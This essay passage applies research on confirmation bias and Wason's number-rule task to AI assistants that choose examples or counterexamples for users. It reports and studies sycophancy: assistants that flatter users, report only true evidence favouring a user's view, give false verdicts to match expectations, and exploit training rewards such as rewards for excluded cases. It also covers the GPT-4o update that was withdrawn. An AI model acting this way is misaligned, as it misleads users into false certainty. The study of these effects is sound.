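The more frequent kind of refutation is not always the more valuable, because some errors do more harm than others. An employer who mainly wants to avoid hiring incompetent people should check the people she judged competent, which is a positive test. A doctor dealing with a dangerous infectious disease should worry more about missed cases, and so re-examine people who tested negative.

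Sometimes a person needs negative tests but cannot easily run them. A university admissions panel can see how its admitted students do, but it learns almost nothing about those it rejected. It can correct its false positives but remain unaware of its false negatives, so its criteria may become too narrow. The panel is then in much the same position as Wason's participants, and an example of a successful student who would have failed its criteria could be very useful.

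### Later defences of positive testing

Austerweil and Griffiths, in *Seeking confirmation is rational for deterministic hypotheses* (2011), proved that positive testing is the best strategy when each hypothesis makes exactly one prediction about the next event in a sequence. Suppose a learner has seen 2, 4, 6 and thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the next number is 8, as her favourite hypothesis predicts. If she asks whether it is 8, she has a 60 percent chance of refuting that hypothesis. If she asks about any other number, such as 10, she refutes it only if the answer is yes, and the chance of that is at most 60 percent.

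The proof also holds if the learner aims to gain as much information as possible. It assumes that people update their beliefs by the rules of probability and test the hypothesis they consider most likely, and four experiments supported both assumptions. The proof does not cover Wason's rule, because "increasing numbers" allows many continuations. Wason thought that familiar number-series puzzles might have misled his participants. Those puzzles do have a single right continuation, so the participants may have used a habit that works well on them.

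Other researchers asked which strategy finds the true rule fastest when there are many candidates. Navarro and Perfors (2011), in *Hypothesis Generation, Sparse Categories, and the Positive Test Strategy*, start with a learner who considers N rules equally likely. If n of them predict that a case will fit, the uncertainty that the learner can expect to have left after hearing the verdict is

$$\frac{n \ln n + (N-n)\ln(N-n)}{N},$$

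which is smallest when n is half of N. The best question is therefore one that splits the remaining rules in half, as in a good game of twenty questions. A learner who could keep every rule in mind would have no reason to prefer positive tests.

However, people can keep only a few rules in mind, and most rules that interest them are *sparse*, which means they cover less than half of the possible cases. Suppose there are 32 independent rules that each cover a fifth of the cases, and a learner is thinking of four of them. If she picks a case that fits all four, she can expect it to fit about 9.6 of the 32 rules. If she picks one that fits none of the four, she can expect it to fit 5.6. The positive test comes closer to the ideal of 16, so she will usually learn more from its result, even about rules she has not thought of.

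In *Confirmation bias is rational when hypotheses are sparse*, Perfors and Navarro (2009) simulated a learner who could consider seven of 128 such rules at a time. Positive testing eliminated wrong rules faster than negative testing and was much more likely to identify the true rule within a given number of questions. They also asked 16 people to list rules that pick out some of the numbers from 1 to 1,000. Of the rules that at least two people listed, 83 percent covered a fifth of the numbers or less.

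Rules do not have to be sparse, since "not a prime number" is as much a rule as "prime number". Navarro and Perfors trace people's preference for sparse rules to similarity. A good category contains things that resemble each other more than they resemble things outside it. It is easier to find a few things that are unusually alike than many, so the best categories tend to be small. For example, "mother, father, daughter, son" is a natural group of relatives, but all the other relatives together are not.

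This argument assumes that rules are independent, which is its weak point when applied to Wason's task. A participant may be thinking of "even numbers increasing by 2", "increasing by 2" and "increasing by equal steps", while the true rule is "increasing". Every triple that fits one of these rules also fits the next. The triple 8-10-12 fits all four, so testing it eliminates none of them. Perfors and Navarro acknowledge that learners can do better than positive testing when they know how rules are related, but they think this is hard to do in Wason's task because there are so many possible rules.

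The defence also depends on people's limited memory, so it would excuse the habit less in an assistant than in a person. An assistant could list 50 rules that fit the evidence so far and look for a case that some of them allow and others rule out.

Some evidence suggests that people adjust their strategy when they know how common the target is. In *People are sensitive to hypothesis sparsity during category discrimination* (Langsford, Hendrickson and colleagues, 2014), 180 people learned to sort drawings of plankton into a target kind and the rest. Participants knew what share belonged to the target kind and could ask for labelled examples from either group. Most often they asked for equal numbers from each, but more of them favoured target examples when targets made up 25 percent of the drawings than when they made up 75 percent. The shift was statistically significant only in trials that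 ended with high scores.

Hendrickson, Navarro and Perfors (2016), in *Sensitivity to hypothesis size during information search*, likewise found that people asked for less positive evidence as hypotheses grew, and for mostly negative evidence when hypotheses were large. Asking for a labelled example differs slightly from proposing one's own case, but these results suggest that positive testing is a default that people can depart from.

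### When the verdict may be wrong

So far, one contrary verdict has been enough to refute a hypothesis. This is no longer true if verdicts contain errors, or if even the best rule has exceptions. Klayman and Ha extend their analysis to these situations by asking how a verdict should change the learner's confidence, p, that her hypothesis is the best rule available. Suppose that even the best rule would meet a contrary verdict in a share e⁺ of positive tests. Let z⁺ now be the learner's own estimate of the chance that a positive test of her hypothesis will go against it. By Bayes' theorem, her new confidence should be

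$$\frac{e^+}{z^+}\,p \;\text{ after a contrary verdict, and }\; \frac{1-e^+}{1-z^+}\,p \;\text{ after an agreeing one.}$$

If e⁺ is zero, a contrary verdict reduces her confidence to zero, as in Wason's task. Otherwise it only lowers it.

Suppose the user who wonders whether coffee causes her headaches thinks the chance is 50 percent. If coffee is the cause, 10 percent of her coffee days will pass without a headache, compared with 50 percent if it isn't. Her estimate of z⁺ is halfway between, at 30 percent. After one coffee day without a headache, her confidence should fall from 50 to 17 percent, and after a second to about 4 percent. If she had instead had a headache on the first coffee day, her confidence should have risen to 64 percent. One counterexample is strong evidence against her hypothesis here, but it doesn't disprove it.

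On average, a positive test changes the learner's confidence by 2(z⁺ − e⁺)p, and the formula for negative tests has the same form. She should therefore choose the kind of test whose chance of a contrary verdict is furthest above the unavoidable error rate. If both kinds of test have the same error rate, the earlier comparison between them still holds.

Results that agree with the hypothesis now matter too, and sometimes they matter more than counterexamples. Suppose the user gives the coffee hypothesis only a 10 percent chance of being true, and 80 percent of coffee days would pass without a headache if it were false. A coffee day with a headache would raise her confidence by about 23 percentage points, while one without a headache would lower it by only about 9. In this case, an assistant that reported only counterexamples would withhold the results that should change her mind most.

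Repeating a test can help when verdicts are unreliable. If a learner considers "increasing by 2" and "increasing" equally likely, and one verdict in five is wrong, hearing that 2-4-7 fits should make her 80 percent confident in "increasing". Hearing it again should raise that to 94 percent if the errors are independent. When she asks an assistant the same question twice, the errors may not be independent, because an assistant that has a fact wrong is likely to get it wrong again.

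Repeating tests also takes time. In *How the possibility of error affects falsification on a task* (Gorman, 1986), some groups knew that up to a fifth of their feedback might be wrong. About 40 percent of the time, these groups correctly concluded that there had been no error, but they had spent so long repeating tests that they failed to test their hypotheses properly. The few successful groups combined disconfirmation with replication. The opposite danger is that people will blame every unwelcome result on error and so protect their hypothesis from refutation. Gorman designed the experiments in *Error, Falsification and Scientific Inference* (1989) to find out whether replication is enough to prevent this.

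Some users do not need a perfect rule. A commuter who believes her train is late on Mondays wants to know whether she can safely leave home ten minutes later. One punctual Monday shows the rule has exceptions, which she probably knew. Hearing how often the train is late would help her more.

### Rewarding excluded cases or real disagreement

A developer could turn Wason's finding into a training target by rewarding an assistant for proposing cases outside the user's hypothesis. This would be easy to score, because scoring would require only the user's hypothesis. But the target would depend on a feature of the rule Wason happened to choose, which was broader than "increasing by 2". If the user believed "increasing by 2" and the true rule was "increasing", an assistant that picked triples at random from those the user's hypothesis excludes would earn the reward every time but produce a counterexample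 only 11.5 percent of the time. If the two rules were swapped, it would still earn the reward every time but never produce a counterexample.

Tests of such an assistant could hide the problem. Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026) deliberately built *FALSIFYBENCH*, a benchmark for language models, around true rules broader than the obvious hypotheses. A model that had merely learned to propose cases that a hypothesis excludes would therefore have an advantage on it.

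The alternative is to reward cases on which H and T disagree. The assistant would then be rewarded for offering 2-4-7 to the user whose hypothesis is too narrow and 1-5-9 to the user whose hypothesis is too broad. If the user was already right, no case would be rewarded, whereas a reward for excluded cases would still reinforce triples such as 3-2-1.

Neither reward would single out 6-4-2, the most successful contrast in Gale and Ball's experiment. A reward for excluded cases would give the same credit to 6-4-2 as to 4-4-4, the least successful contrast.

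Scoring disagreement is harder because it requires the true verdict on each case. A short program can supply that verdict in a number puzzle. But nobody knows T for the user with headaches, and scoring based on guesses may reward the assistant for talking her out of a correct hypothesis.

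## What changes when the assistant chooses the examples

In Wason's task, people think up their own triples and ask whether they fit the rule. When an assistant offers counterexamples, it chooses the examples instead. The user sees only the ones it picks, and what she should conclude from an example depends on how the assistant picked it. Even a true example can mislead her if she misunderstands how the assistant chose it.

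### Five chatbots and a hidden rule

Batista and Griffiths recruited 557 adults online to play a rule discovery game with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The hidden rule was that all three numbers must be even. Each participant saw 2-4-6, typed a guess at the rule, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the guess was to be right. Two more rounds followed. In each, the chatbot showed a new triple that fitted the rule, and the participant guessed and rated again. Participants could not ask about triples of their own.

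The chatbot had different instructions in each of five groups. If a participant guessed "increases by 2", the confirming chatbot might show 8-10-12 and the counterexample chatbot might show 2-8-14.

| Chatbot | Instructions | Found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random | show triples from a fixed list of random even numbers | 28 of 95 (29.5%) |
| Counterexample | show even triples that break the participant's hypothesis | 14 of 99 (14.1%) |
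| Agreeable | praise the participant's thinking | 12 of 102 (11.8%) |
| Confirming | show even triples that fit the participant's hypothesis | 9 of 107 (8.4%) |
| Default | run the game, with no advice on choosing triples | 6 of 101 (5.9%) |

The paper gives only the percentages. The head counts reproduce those percentages, the total of 504 people who gave a final hypothesis, and the paper's overall test statistic.

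This result is disappointing for the training proposal. Counterexamples beat confirming examples by 5.7 percentage points, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.143). They beat the default chatbot by 8.2 points, but the p-value of 0.043 comes from a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. The 95 percent confidence interval for that difference just includes zero, and the difference amounts to eight people.

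Random examples did about twice as well as counterexamples. Batista and Griffiths report no test of that difference, but a standard chi-square test on the participant counts gives a p-value of about 0.01. The experiment therefore supports the claim that random examples beat counterexamples more strongly than the claim that counterexamples beat an ordinary chatbot.

Confidence changed much more than discovery did. Between the first and last rounds, it rose by an average of 9.5 points with the confirming chatbot and 5.4 with the default one. It fell by 20.6 points with counterexamples and by 56.8 with random examples, even though the random-examples group found the rule most often. Participants who saw confirming examples became more confident in rules that were nearly always wrong.

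Within the counterexample group, people who found the rule also seem to have become more doubtful than those who didn't. Those who failed to find it lost 15.8 points on average, while the whole group lost 20.6. Those who found it must therefore have lost around 50, assuming that people who gave ratings were as successful as the rest. Perhaps they distrusted their latest guess because the chatbot's triples had already disproved their earlier ones.

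Batista and Griffiths also conclude that the default chatbot was statistically equivalent to the confirming one. This standard is loose for discovery, because they counted any difference within 11.9 points as equivalent and only 5.9 percent of the default group discovered the rule. Confidence rose similarly in both groups, which is better evidence that an ordinary chatbot tends to confirm, possibly because people rate agreement highly during training.

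Uneven dropout could have made the random chatbot look more effective than it was. In its group, 16.1 percent of participants left without giving a final rating, compared with 1.8 percent in the confirming group, and those who left may have been the most confused. But even if they are all counted as failures, the random group's discovery rate falls to about 25 percent, which is still the highest.

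The scoring may have hidden some of the benefit of counterexamples. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, judged the final hypotheses and was instructed to accept only "even numbers" with no further condition. A participant who moved from "even numbers going up by 2" to "even numbers in ascending order" had dropped a false restriction, but scored the same as someone who had learned nothing. Batista and Griffiths also do not report how often the chatbot instructed to give counterexamples produced triples that contradicted the participant's hypothesis. If it often failed to do so, the experiment understates the benefit of counterexamples.

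Every triple fitted the true rule, so participants could never see one that broke it. Someone who believed the rule was "any three numbers" could notice that odd numbers never appeared, but no single triple would refute that belief. The experiment therefore tests only counterexamples that show a hypothesis is too narrow.

### Finding an example or receiving one

None of the five groups proposed its own triples, so the experiment cannot show whether any chatbot did better than letting people investigate alone. Other research suggests that choosing one's own examples can help. Markant and Gureckis (2014), in *Is it better to select or to receive?*, compared people who chose their observations in a category-learning task with "yoked" participants, who each saw the same sequence another person had chosen. The difference in performance between the two groups depended on the structure of the category.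 MacDonald and Frank (2016) replicated the advantage of choosing.

Choosing their own examples may help people by keeping them attentive and motivated, in which case an assistant that supplies the examples loses some of the benefit. Markant and Gureckis argue instead that people choose observations relevant to their own current hypotheses, whereas a yoked participant gets observations chosen to suit someone else's. If they are right, an assistant might keep the advantage by asking for the user's hypothesis and choosing examples relevant to it.

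What a user can infer from an example also depends on who chose it. Suppose she is wondering whether the rule is "rising by 2" or just "rising". If she proposes 8-10-12 and is told that it fits, the answer gives her no reason to favour either rule, because 8-10-12 fits both. But if an assistant picks 8-10-12 at random from the triples that fit the rule, the example favours "rising by 2", because a random rising triple would rarely go up in twos.

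Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, explain this difference by how the examples are chosen. In *weak sampling*, someone picks a case without regard to the true rule and then learns whether it fits. In *strong sampling*, the case is drawn at random from those that fit the rule. If |h| cases fit a rule, each has a probability of 1/|h| under strong sampling, so an example that fits both a narrow rule and a broad one favors the narrow one. A user who assumes that confirming examples were chosen by strong sampling will therefore become surer of her hypothesis than if she had proposed the same triples herself.

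### Why agreement raises confidence without adding knowledge

Batista and Griffiths prove that this can happen to a perfectly rational user, as long as she does not know how the assistant picks its examples. She has seen some initial data d₀, such as the triple 2-4-6, and gives each possible rule h a probability p(h | d₀). She states one of these rules, h*, choosing each as often as its probability warrants. The assistant replies with an example d₁ that it has drawn from h*. She takes d₁ for a random draw from the true rule and updates her beliefs by Bayes' theorem. Averaged over the rules she might state and the examples she might receive, her new belief in any rule h is

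$$\sum_{d_1} \frac{p(d_1 \mid h)\,p(h \mid d_0)}{\sum_{h'} p(d_1 \mid h')\,p(h' \mid d_0)} \; \sum_{h^*} p(d_1 \mid h^*)\,p(h^* \mid d_0).$$

The fraction is her new belief in h after she sees d₁, and its denominator is how strongly she expected to see d₁. The sum on the right is how often the assistant actually shows d₁. These two quantities are equal because the assistant draws its examples from her own beliefs, so they cancel and leave

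$$\sum_{d_1} p(d_1 \mid h)\,p(h \mid d_0) = p(h \mid d_0),$$

which is the belief she started with. The true rule appears nowhere in the calculation. If the assistant drew examples from the true rule instead, each one would on average favour that rule over its rivals, and the user would eventually find it if it was among the rules she was considering.

Her average belief can stay the same while she grows more confident. Suppose, for example, that she is considering only triples of even numbers from 2 to 20 and is evenly split between "rising by 2", which has 8 such triples, and "rising by equal steps", which has 20. If she states "rising by 2", the example must rise by 2, and her belief in that rule goes up to 71 percent. If she states "equal steps", there is a 40 percent chance that the example rises by 2, which also raises her belief in "rising by 2" to 71 percent. If the example doesn't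 rise by 2, that belief falls to zero. The average of these outcomes is 50 percent, which is where she began.

But the average does not describe any individual user's experience. If a user keeps stating "rising by 2", each example multiplies the odds in that rule's favour by 2.5, and after five examples she is 99 percent sure of it. If many users like her talk to the assistant for long enough, about half will become certain of "rising by 2" and the other half of "equal steps", even if the true rule is "all even".

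The proof assumes that users sometimes state a rule other than the one they think most likely. If a user always states her favourite, her belief moves towards it on average, whether or not it is true. In this respect, the theorem makes an agreeable assistant look less harmful than it would be for such a user.

Confidence rose with the confirming and default chatbots, which agrees with the theory. The claim that average belief does not move is harder to check, because the paper reports how many participants had the right rule at the end but not how many had it at the start. The confirming chatbot also differed slightly from the assistant in the proof, since its examples had to fit the true rule as well as the user's. Someone who guessed "increases by 2" could see 8-10-12 but never 3-5-7, which fits that guess but not the true rule.

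### Why a counterexample can teach less than a random example

Batista and Griffiths credit the random chatbot's success to triples that fitted the true rule but violated people's expectations. Counterexamples do that too, so this cannot explain why the counterexample chatbot did worse than the random one. It may have done worse because it chose triples too close to the user's hypothesis.

The following illustration is invented. It uses the same even numbers from 2 to 20, which make 1,000 ordered triples, but the user now starts by considering four rules equally likely. The true rule is "all even", and she assumes that every example is drawn at random from the triples that fit the true rule. The table shows her belief in each rule after she sees 2-4-6 and then after one more triple.

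| Rule | Triples that fit | After 2-4-6 | After 2-4-6 and 2-8-14 | After 2-4-6 and 14-2-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rising by 2 | 8 | 68% | 0% | 0% |
| rising by equal steps | 20 | 27% | 97% | 0% |
| rising | 120 | 4.5% | 2.7% | 0% |
| all even | 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.04% | 100% |

After 2-4-6, her best guess is "rising by 2". The triple 2-8-14 is a valid counterexample to that guess, but it still rises by equal steps. She switches to "equal steps" and becomes 97 percent sure of it, although it is also wrong, while her belief in the true rule falls from 0.5 to 0.04 percent. A second counterexample of the same kind, such as 2-4-10, would refute "equal steps" and leave her almost certain of "rising". She would need a third to reach the true rule, but participants in the experiment saw only two new triples.

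A random even triple would help her more. Of the 1,000 triples, 880 are not in increasing order, so a random one eliminates all three wrong rules 88 percent of the time. For example, 14-2-8 eliminates all three, although it contains the same numbers as 2-8-14.

The problem is how the assistant chooses among counterexamples. A random choice from the 992 even triples that break "rising by 2" would reveal the true rule 89 percent of the time. A near miss such as 2-8-14 changes one feature of the user's hypothesis and keeps the others, so she is likely to keep them too. Almost any even triple would have refuted her first guess, so she gained nothing from the assistant's effort to find a counterexample.

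Real participants did not behave like this user. With random examples, she would almost always become certain of the right rule, but only 29.5 percent of participants given random examples found it, and that group's confidence fell sharply. Counterexamples make her surer of her new guess, but they made participants less sure. People also consider many more than four rules and do not calculate as she does. The explanation can still be tested, because if it is right, participants whose counterexamples did not rise should have found the rule more often than those who saw near misses.

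### Choosing examples as a teacher would

A helpful teacher would choose 14-2-8 over 2-8-14. Shafto and colleagues describe such a teacher with the formula

$$p_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h) \propto p_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d)^{\alpha}.$$

The teacher knows the true rule h and favours examples d that would lead the learner to believe h. The larger α is, the more strongly the teacher prefers the examples that do this best. The learner assumes that the teacher chooses this way and infers which rule would have led the teacher to pick the examples she sees.

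*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) gives a simple example. The sets {2, 2, 2} and {2, 18, 202} both consist of even numbers, and if numbers may repeat, a random draw is equally likely to produce either. But a learner who sees the first set would probably conclude that the rule is "the number 2". The second set is better because it rules out more alternatives.

People teach this way without being told to. In one experiment by Shafto and colleagues, students had to convey the position of a hidden rectangle by marking two points, which the computer labelled as inside or outside. They strongly favoured the corners for inside points and nearly always placed outside points close to the edge. Learners who were told that a teacher had chosen the points guessed rectangles that had two inside points near opposite corners. Learners who chose their own points did not tend to do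 this. A learner needs six well-placed points to be certain of a rectangle from the labels alone, but can make a good guess from two by trusting the teacher.

This shortcut works only if the learner is right about how the examples were chosen. In their second experiment, Shafto and colleagues showed 84 people three lines of different lengths as examples of a "widget" and asked which other lengths could be widgets. People had chosen some of the sets for teaching, and the other sets were random. The experimenters described each kind of set truthfully to some participants and falsely to others. Participants accepted a narrower range of lengths when they thought a teacher had chosen the lines, which makes sense because a teacher would include the extremes and three random lines probably would not. They accepted the widest range when they saw a teacher's choices but believed them to be random.

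A user who trusts her assistant as a teacher could therefore draw an even stronger wrong conclusion from 2-8-14. A teacher who wanted to convey "all even" would be unlikely to choose a triple with equal steps, so she has good reason to think that the equal steps matter. But the assistant may only have been looking for a triple that disproved her last guess.

Examples chosen to teach can work better than random ones. In *Toward In-Context Teaching*, Ross and Andreas (2024) gave people ten minutes to work out what a mystery machine did with numbers. The machine accepted only some inputs, and it multiplied each of these by one constant and added another. A hint from a fictitious "Dr. Smith" gave people a false belief about either the accepted inputs or the added constant. They then learned from examples chosen by GPT-4, at random, or by a program that inferred their misconception and picked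 the example that would most increase their belief in the truth. Both GPT-4 and the program did significantly better than random selection.

The benefit came from students with a false belief about which inputs the machine accepted. If a student thinks it accepts numbers above 4 but it accepts whole numbers above 2, only 3 and 4 can reveal the mistake, and random examples will often miss them. In the game that Batista and Griffiths used, by contrast, almost any random even triple would refute "increases by 2". A deliberate search for counterexamples is therefore most useful when they are rare. For example, a user who thinks that all mammals bear live young is unlikely to come across a platypus by looking at random mammals.

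Language models seem able to choose examples for a learner when they know the answer. In *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026) showed models a map of connected points with rewards, and the route of a learner who knew only some of the connections. Each model had to reveal one connection that would help the learner earn more. Most models' choices resembled those of an ideal teacher who infers what the learner is missing. Human teaching had improved when people were asked to identify connections the learner probably did not know, but the same exercise did not reliably improve the models' teaching.

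All these teachers knew T, but an assistant that offers counterexamples often will not. Gale and Ball knew it when they chose 6-4-2, the models had the complete map, and Ross and Andreas even supplied the correct outputs for the inputs GPT-4 chose.

### When counterexamples give a false impression

Counterexamples can also make a good hypothesis look bad. Suppose a gardener's hypothesis is that a spray usually cures mildew, and she thinks it equally likely that the spray works in 80 percent of gardens or in 20 percent. The true figure is 80 percent. Her assistant, trained to offer counterexamples, searches its records and tells her about five gardens where the spray failed.

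If she takes these for random gardens, each failure is four times as likely under the lower success rate as under the higher one. Together they shift the odds by

$$\left(\frac{0.8}{0.2}\right)^5 = 1{,}024$$

to one in favour of the false figure, and she ends up 99.9 percent sure that the spray seldom works. Every report was true. But an assistant that looks only for failures could find five of them in a large set of records whichever rate was correct, so they should hardly have changed her mind.

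She needs to know how many gardens the assistant searched. If it found five failures among ten gardens, the evidence favours neither rate. If it found five among 25, the 20 successes outweigh the failures, and the odds favour the true figure by more than a billion to one. Selection matters here because her claim is about how often the spray works. If she had claimed that it *always* works, one genuine failure would have refuted her, however the assistant found it.

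People often overlook this kind of selection. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) had participants estimate the average of six random numbers between 50 and 150. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the side they had guessed. It added numbers from the other side only to reach a minimum of three.

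Suppose a participant first saw 130, guessed "above", and then saw 110, 130 and 150. These four numbers average 130. But the two hidden numbers must be below 100, where the possible numbers average 70, so the best estimate of the average of all six is 110. Participants had to answer questions about the selection rule correctly before they started, yet a substantial share averaged only the numbers they could see. A reminder to think about the hidden numbers reduced this neglect by about half, and harder arithmetic increased it.

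Warning people only that some examples are missing may do very little. In *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect* (López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas, 2022), people guessed whether 10, 40 or 60 percent of the balls in an urn were red. The computer drew five balls at a time and showed every red one, but only a tenth of the blue ones. The highest answer, 60 percent, was correct about a third of the time. People who knew the exact selection rule gave that answer 31 percent of the time. Those who knew only that some balls were missing gave it 53 percent of the time, almost as often as people who had no warning, at 57 percent. The vague warning did not make people less confident either.

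Neither experiment used counterexamples, but both suggest that a label such as "this assistant looks for exceptions" would not be enough. The assistant would do better to say that it looked for failures and found five among 25 gardens. The user would then know exactly how it selected the evidence and have little arithmetic to do.

An assistant can mislead even a user who reasons perfectly by choosing which true facts to report. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulated users deciding whether a claim was true. In each of 100 rounds, the user stated an opinion, and the chatbot saw two pieces of evidence and reported one. Each piece had a 60 percent chance of pointing towards the truth. When the chatbot sometimes chose the piece that best supported the user's opinion, more users became at least 99 percent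 sure of the falsehood, even though the chatbot never lied. This happened even when users knew that the chatbot might be choosing evidence to please them, as long as it did so in at least a fifth of the rounds.

In the same model, a chatbot could always report the true piece of evidence least favourable to the user's stated opinion. If the user took these reports for random ones, her belief in the truth would tend to rise when it was below about 71 percent and fall when it was above. She would be unlikely to become certain of the falsehood, but she would not settle on the truth either. If the chatbot instead picked one of the two pieces of evidence at random, she would eventually become almost certain of the truth.

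## What changes when user approval replaces the true rule

So far, the assistant has misled users only by choosing which true cases to show them. Training that rewards it for pleasing users can also make it give false verdicts. It might wrongly tell a user who believes the rule is "increasing by 2" that 2-4-7 does not fit the rule, because she expects to hear that.

False verdicts about whether a triple fits the rule are harder to correct for than a biased choice of triples. In Batista and Griffiths's experiment, the confirming and counterexample chatbots showed only triples that fitted the true rule, so they could bias the choice of triples but not the verdicts. A user shown a biased selection could correct for this by proposing her own triple, if she got a true answer. When the verdicts are false, proposing her own triples doesn't help, because the same assistant judges them.

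Wason's experimenter judged each triple by the true rule, regardless of what the participant hoped to hear. A participant who tried 6-4-2 and heard "does not fit" learned something about the rule, because the experimenter would have said "fits" if the triple had fitted. If an assistant says "does not fit" whenever the user expects it, the user learns nothing about the rule from the answer, however sensible the test was.

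### How long a user waits for a refutation

The following calculation is an illustration and does not come from any study. Let z be the chance that a test refutes a wrong hypothesis when every verdict is true. Let e be the share of surprising verdicts that the assistant changes to match the user's expectation. Each test then refutes the hypothesis with probability z(1 − e), so the average number of tests up to the first refutation is

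$$\frac{1}{z(1-e)}.$$

Here z is 11.5 percent, the chance that a random negative test refutes "increasing by 2" when the true rule is "increasing" and the numbers run from 1 to 10. The last column of the table applies to a user who began 50 percent sure of her hypothesis, with "increasing" as the only alternative.

| Surprising verdicts changed (e) | Chance that a test refutes H | Average wait | Chance that 20 tests all agree with H | Confidence in H that 20 agreeing tests justify |
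|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 11.5% | 8.7 tests | 9% | 92% |
| half | 5.7% | 17 tests | 31% | 77% |
| nine in ten | 1.1% | 87 tests | 79% | 56% |
| all | 0% | endless | 100% | 50% |

A user who trusts the assistant will be 92 percent sure of her rule after 20 agreeing verdicts, whichever row she is in, but in the bottom row she should still be at 50 percent. If she goes on to 50 negative tests, she will be 99.8 percent sure of a wrong rule and, unlike someone who never tested it, will believe she has done everything possible to refute it.

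Choosing better tests helps as long as some surprising verdicts get through. Changing only the last number of 2-4-6 raises z to 56 percent, which cuts the wait in the third row from 87 tests to 18. In the bottom row, the choice of test makes no difference.

The assistant can match a user's expectation only if it can guess what she expects. She could hide her hypothesis and ask only whether 2-4-7 fits, but then the assistant couldn't look for counterexamples to her hypothesis. Training it to offer counterexamples therefore depends on the same information that makes flattery possible. One copy of the assistant could choose the case and another could judge it without seeing her hypothesis.

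### How approval becomes a reward

Developers commonly turn approval into a reward in three steps. Raters compare two replies to the same message and pick the one they like better. Developers then train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict these choices. It gives each reply y to a message x a score r(x, y), and in the most widely used version the predicted chance that raters prefer y to another reply y′ is

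$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(r(x,y')-r(x,y)\right)}.$$

Finally, they use its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving too far from the assistant's earlier behaviour.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what these steps do to agreement. If π₀(y | x) is the probability that the assistant gives reply y before this training, then under ideal conditions its probability afterwards is

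$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(\beta\, r(x,y)\right),$$

where β measures how strongly the training pursues the reward.

An invented example shows how a slight preference can cause a large change in behaviour. Suppose that before training, an assistant endorses users' mistaken hypotheses 20 percent of the time, and that raters prefer the endorsement to a correction 60 percent of the time. If all endorsements earn one score and all corrections another, training multiplies the odds of an endorsement by 1.5 to the power β. With β = 5, the odds rise by a factor of 7.6, and the assistant endorses mistaken hypotheses 65 percent of the time. If raters had preferred the correction by the same margin, the rate would have fallen to 3 percent.

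So the direction of the change depends on what raters prefer, and its size depends on how hard the developers train. The change also depends on the assistant's earlier behaviour, because training can't amplify a falsehood that the assistant never endorses.

### How people rate agreement and disagreement

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) tested whether people prefer replies that match the user's beliefs, using 15,000 pairs of replies from an Anthropic dataset of human choices. They had a language model label each pair for 23 features, such as which reply was more polite or more truthful, and used a regression to estimate how much each feature affected the raters' choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, but no feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage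 points. Truthful replies also had an advantage.

Sharma and colleagues then collected 266 misconceptions, such as the idea that the sun looks yellow from space, and compared persuasive defences of them with corrections. The reward model that Anthropic had used for its assistant Claude 2 scored the defence above a bare contradiction, such as "Actually, that doesn't seem right to me", 95 percent of the time. It usually scored corrections that explained the mistake above the defence, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the defence higher 45 percent of the time. Human raters, who could not look anything up, also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

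This suggests that a counterexample with an explanation would earn more approval than a flat "no". It also suggests that approval is least reliable on questions whose answers the user can't easily judge, which are the ones where she most needs help.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three more recent experiments, in which 2,405 participants in the United States rated assistants that had agreed or disagreed with them. In two, people imagined being in a dispute in which an online community had judged them wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns.

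Participants rated the endorsing replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality, and rated themselves about 13 percent more likely to come back. In the live conversations, the endorsements made people feel 25 percent more in the right and 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship. Participants often called the sycophantic models "objective" or "fair", so a developer could hardly have detected the sycophancy from their ratings.

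The study had no neutral chatbot for comparison, because people tended to read neutral replies as mild endorsements. The ratings therefore can't show whether people reward agreement or punish disagreement. A developer who wants to reward counterexamples would need to know which, because if people punish disagreement, every counterexample would be rated lower, but if they reward agreement, saying something kind first might be enough.

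Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) found a similar result for politics in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. In three experiments, 3,285 participants talked to chatbots about four political topics. They consistently preferred the sycophantic chatbots to disagreeable ones that challenged their beliefs, and saw the sycophantic ones as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased.

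Rathje and colleagues also found that people enjoyed sycophantic chatbots for their validation, but that the chatbots' one-sided choice of facts made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. That leaves some room for an assistant that is friendly to the user and balanced about the facts. However, Cheng and colleagues found that making replies warmer and more human in style did not significantly change how people rated their quality, which is a reason not to expect too much from friendliness alone.

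Few people will mind hearing that 2-4-7 fits a rule about numbers, and a user who asked for help with a puzzle may be grateful. Moral conduct and politics are touchier subjects. The penalty for a counterexample probably grows with how much the user has invested in the hypothesis, so ratings collected on puzzles would understate it for those subjects.

### What happened to models in training

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it was too sycophantic. The update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It believes that this and several other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

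The checks before release also relied on approval. A small group of users tried the update and liked it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, and it followed the users' judgement and released the update. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Since OpenAI changed several things at once, we can't tell from this episode how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

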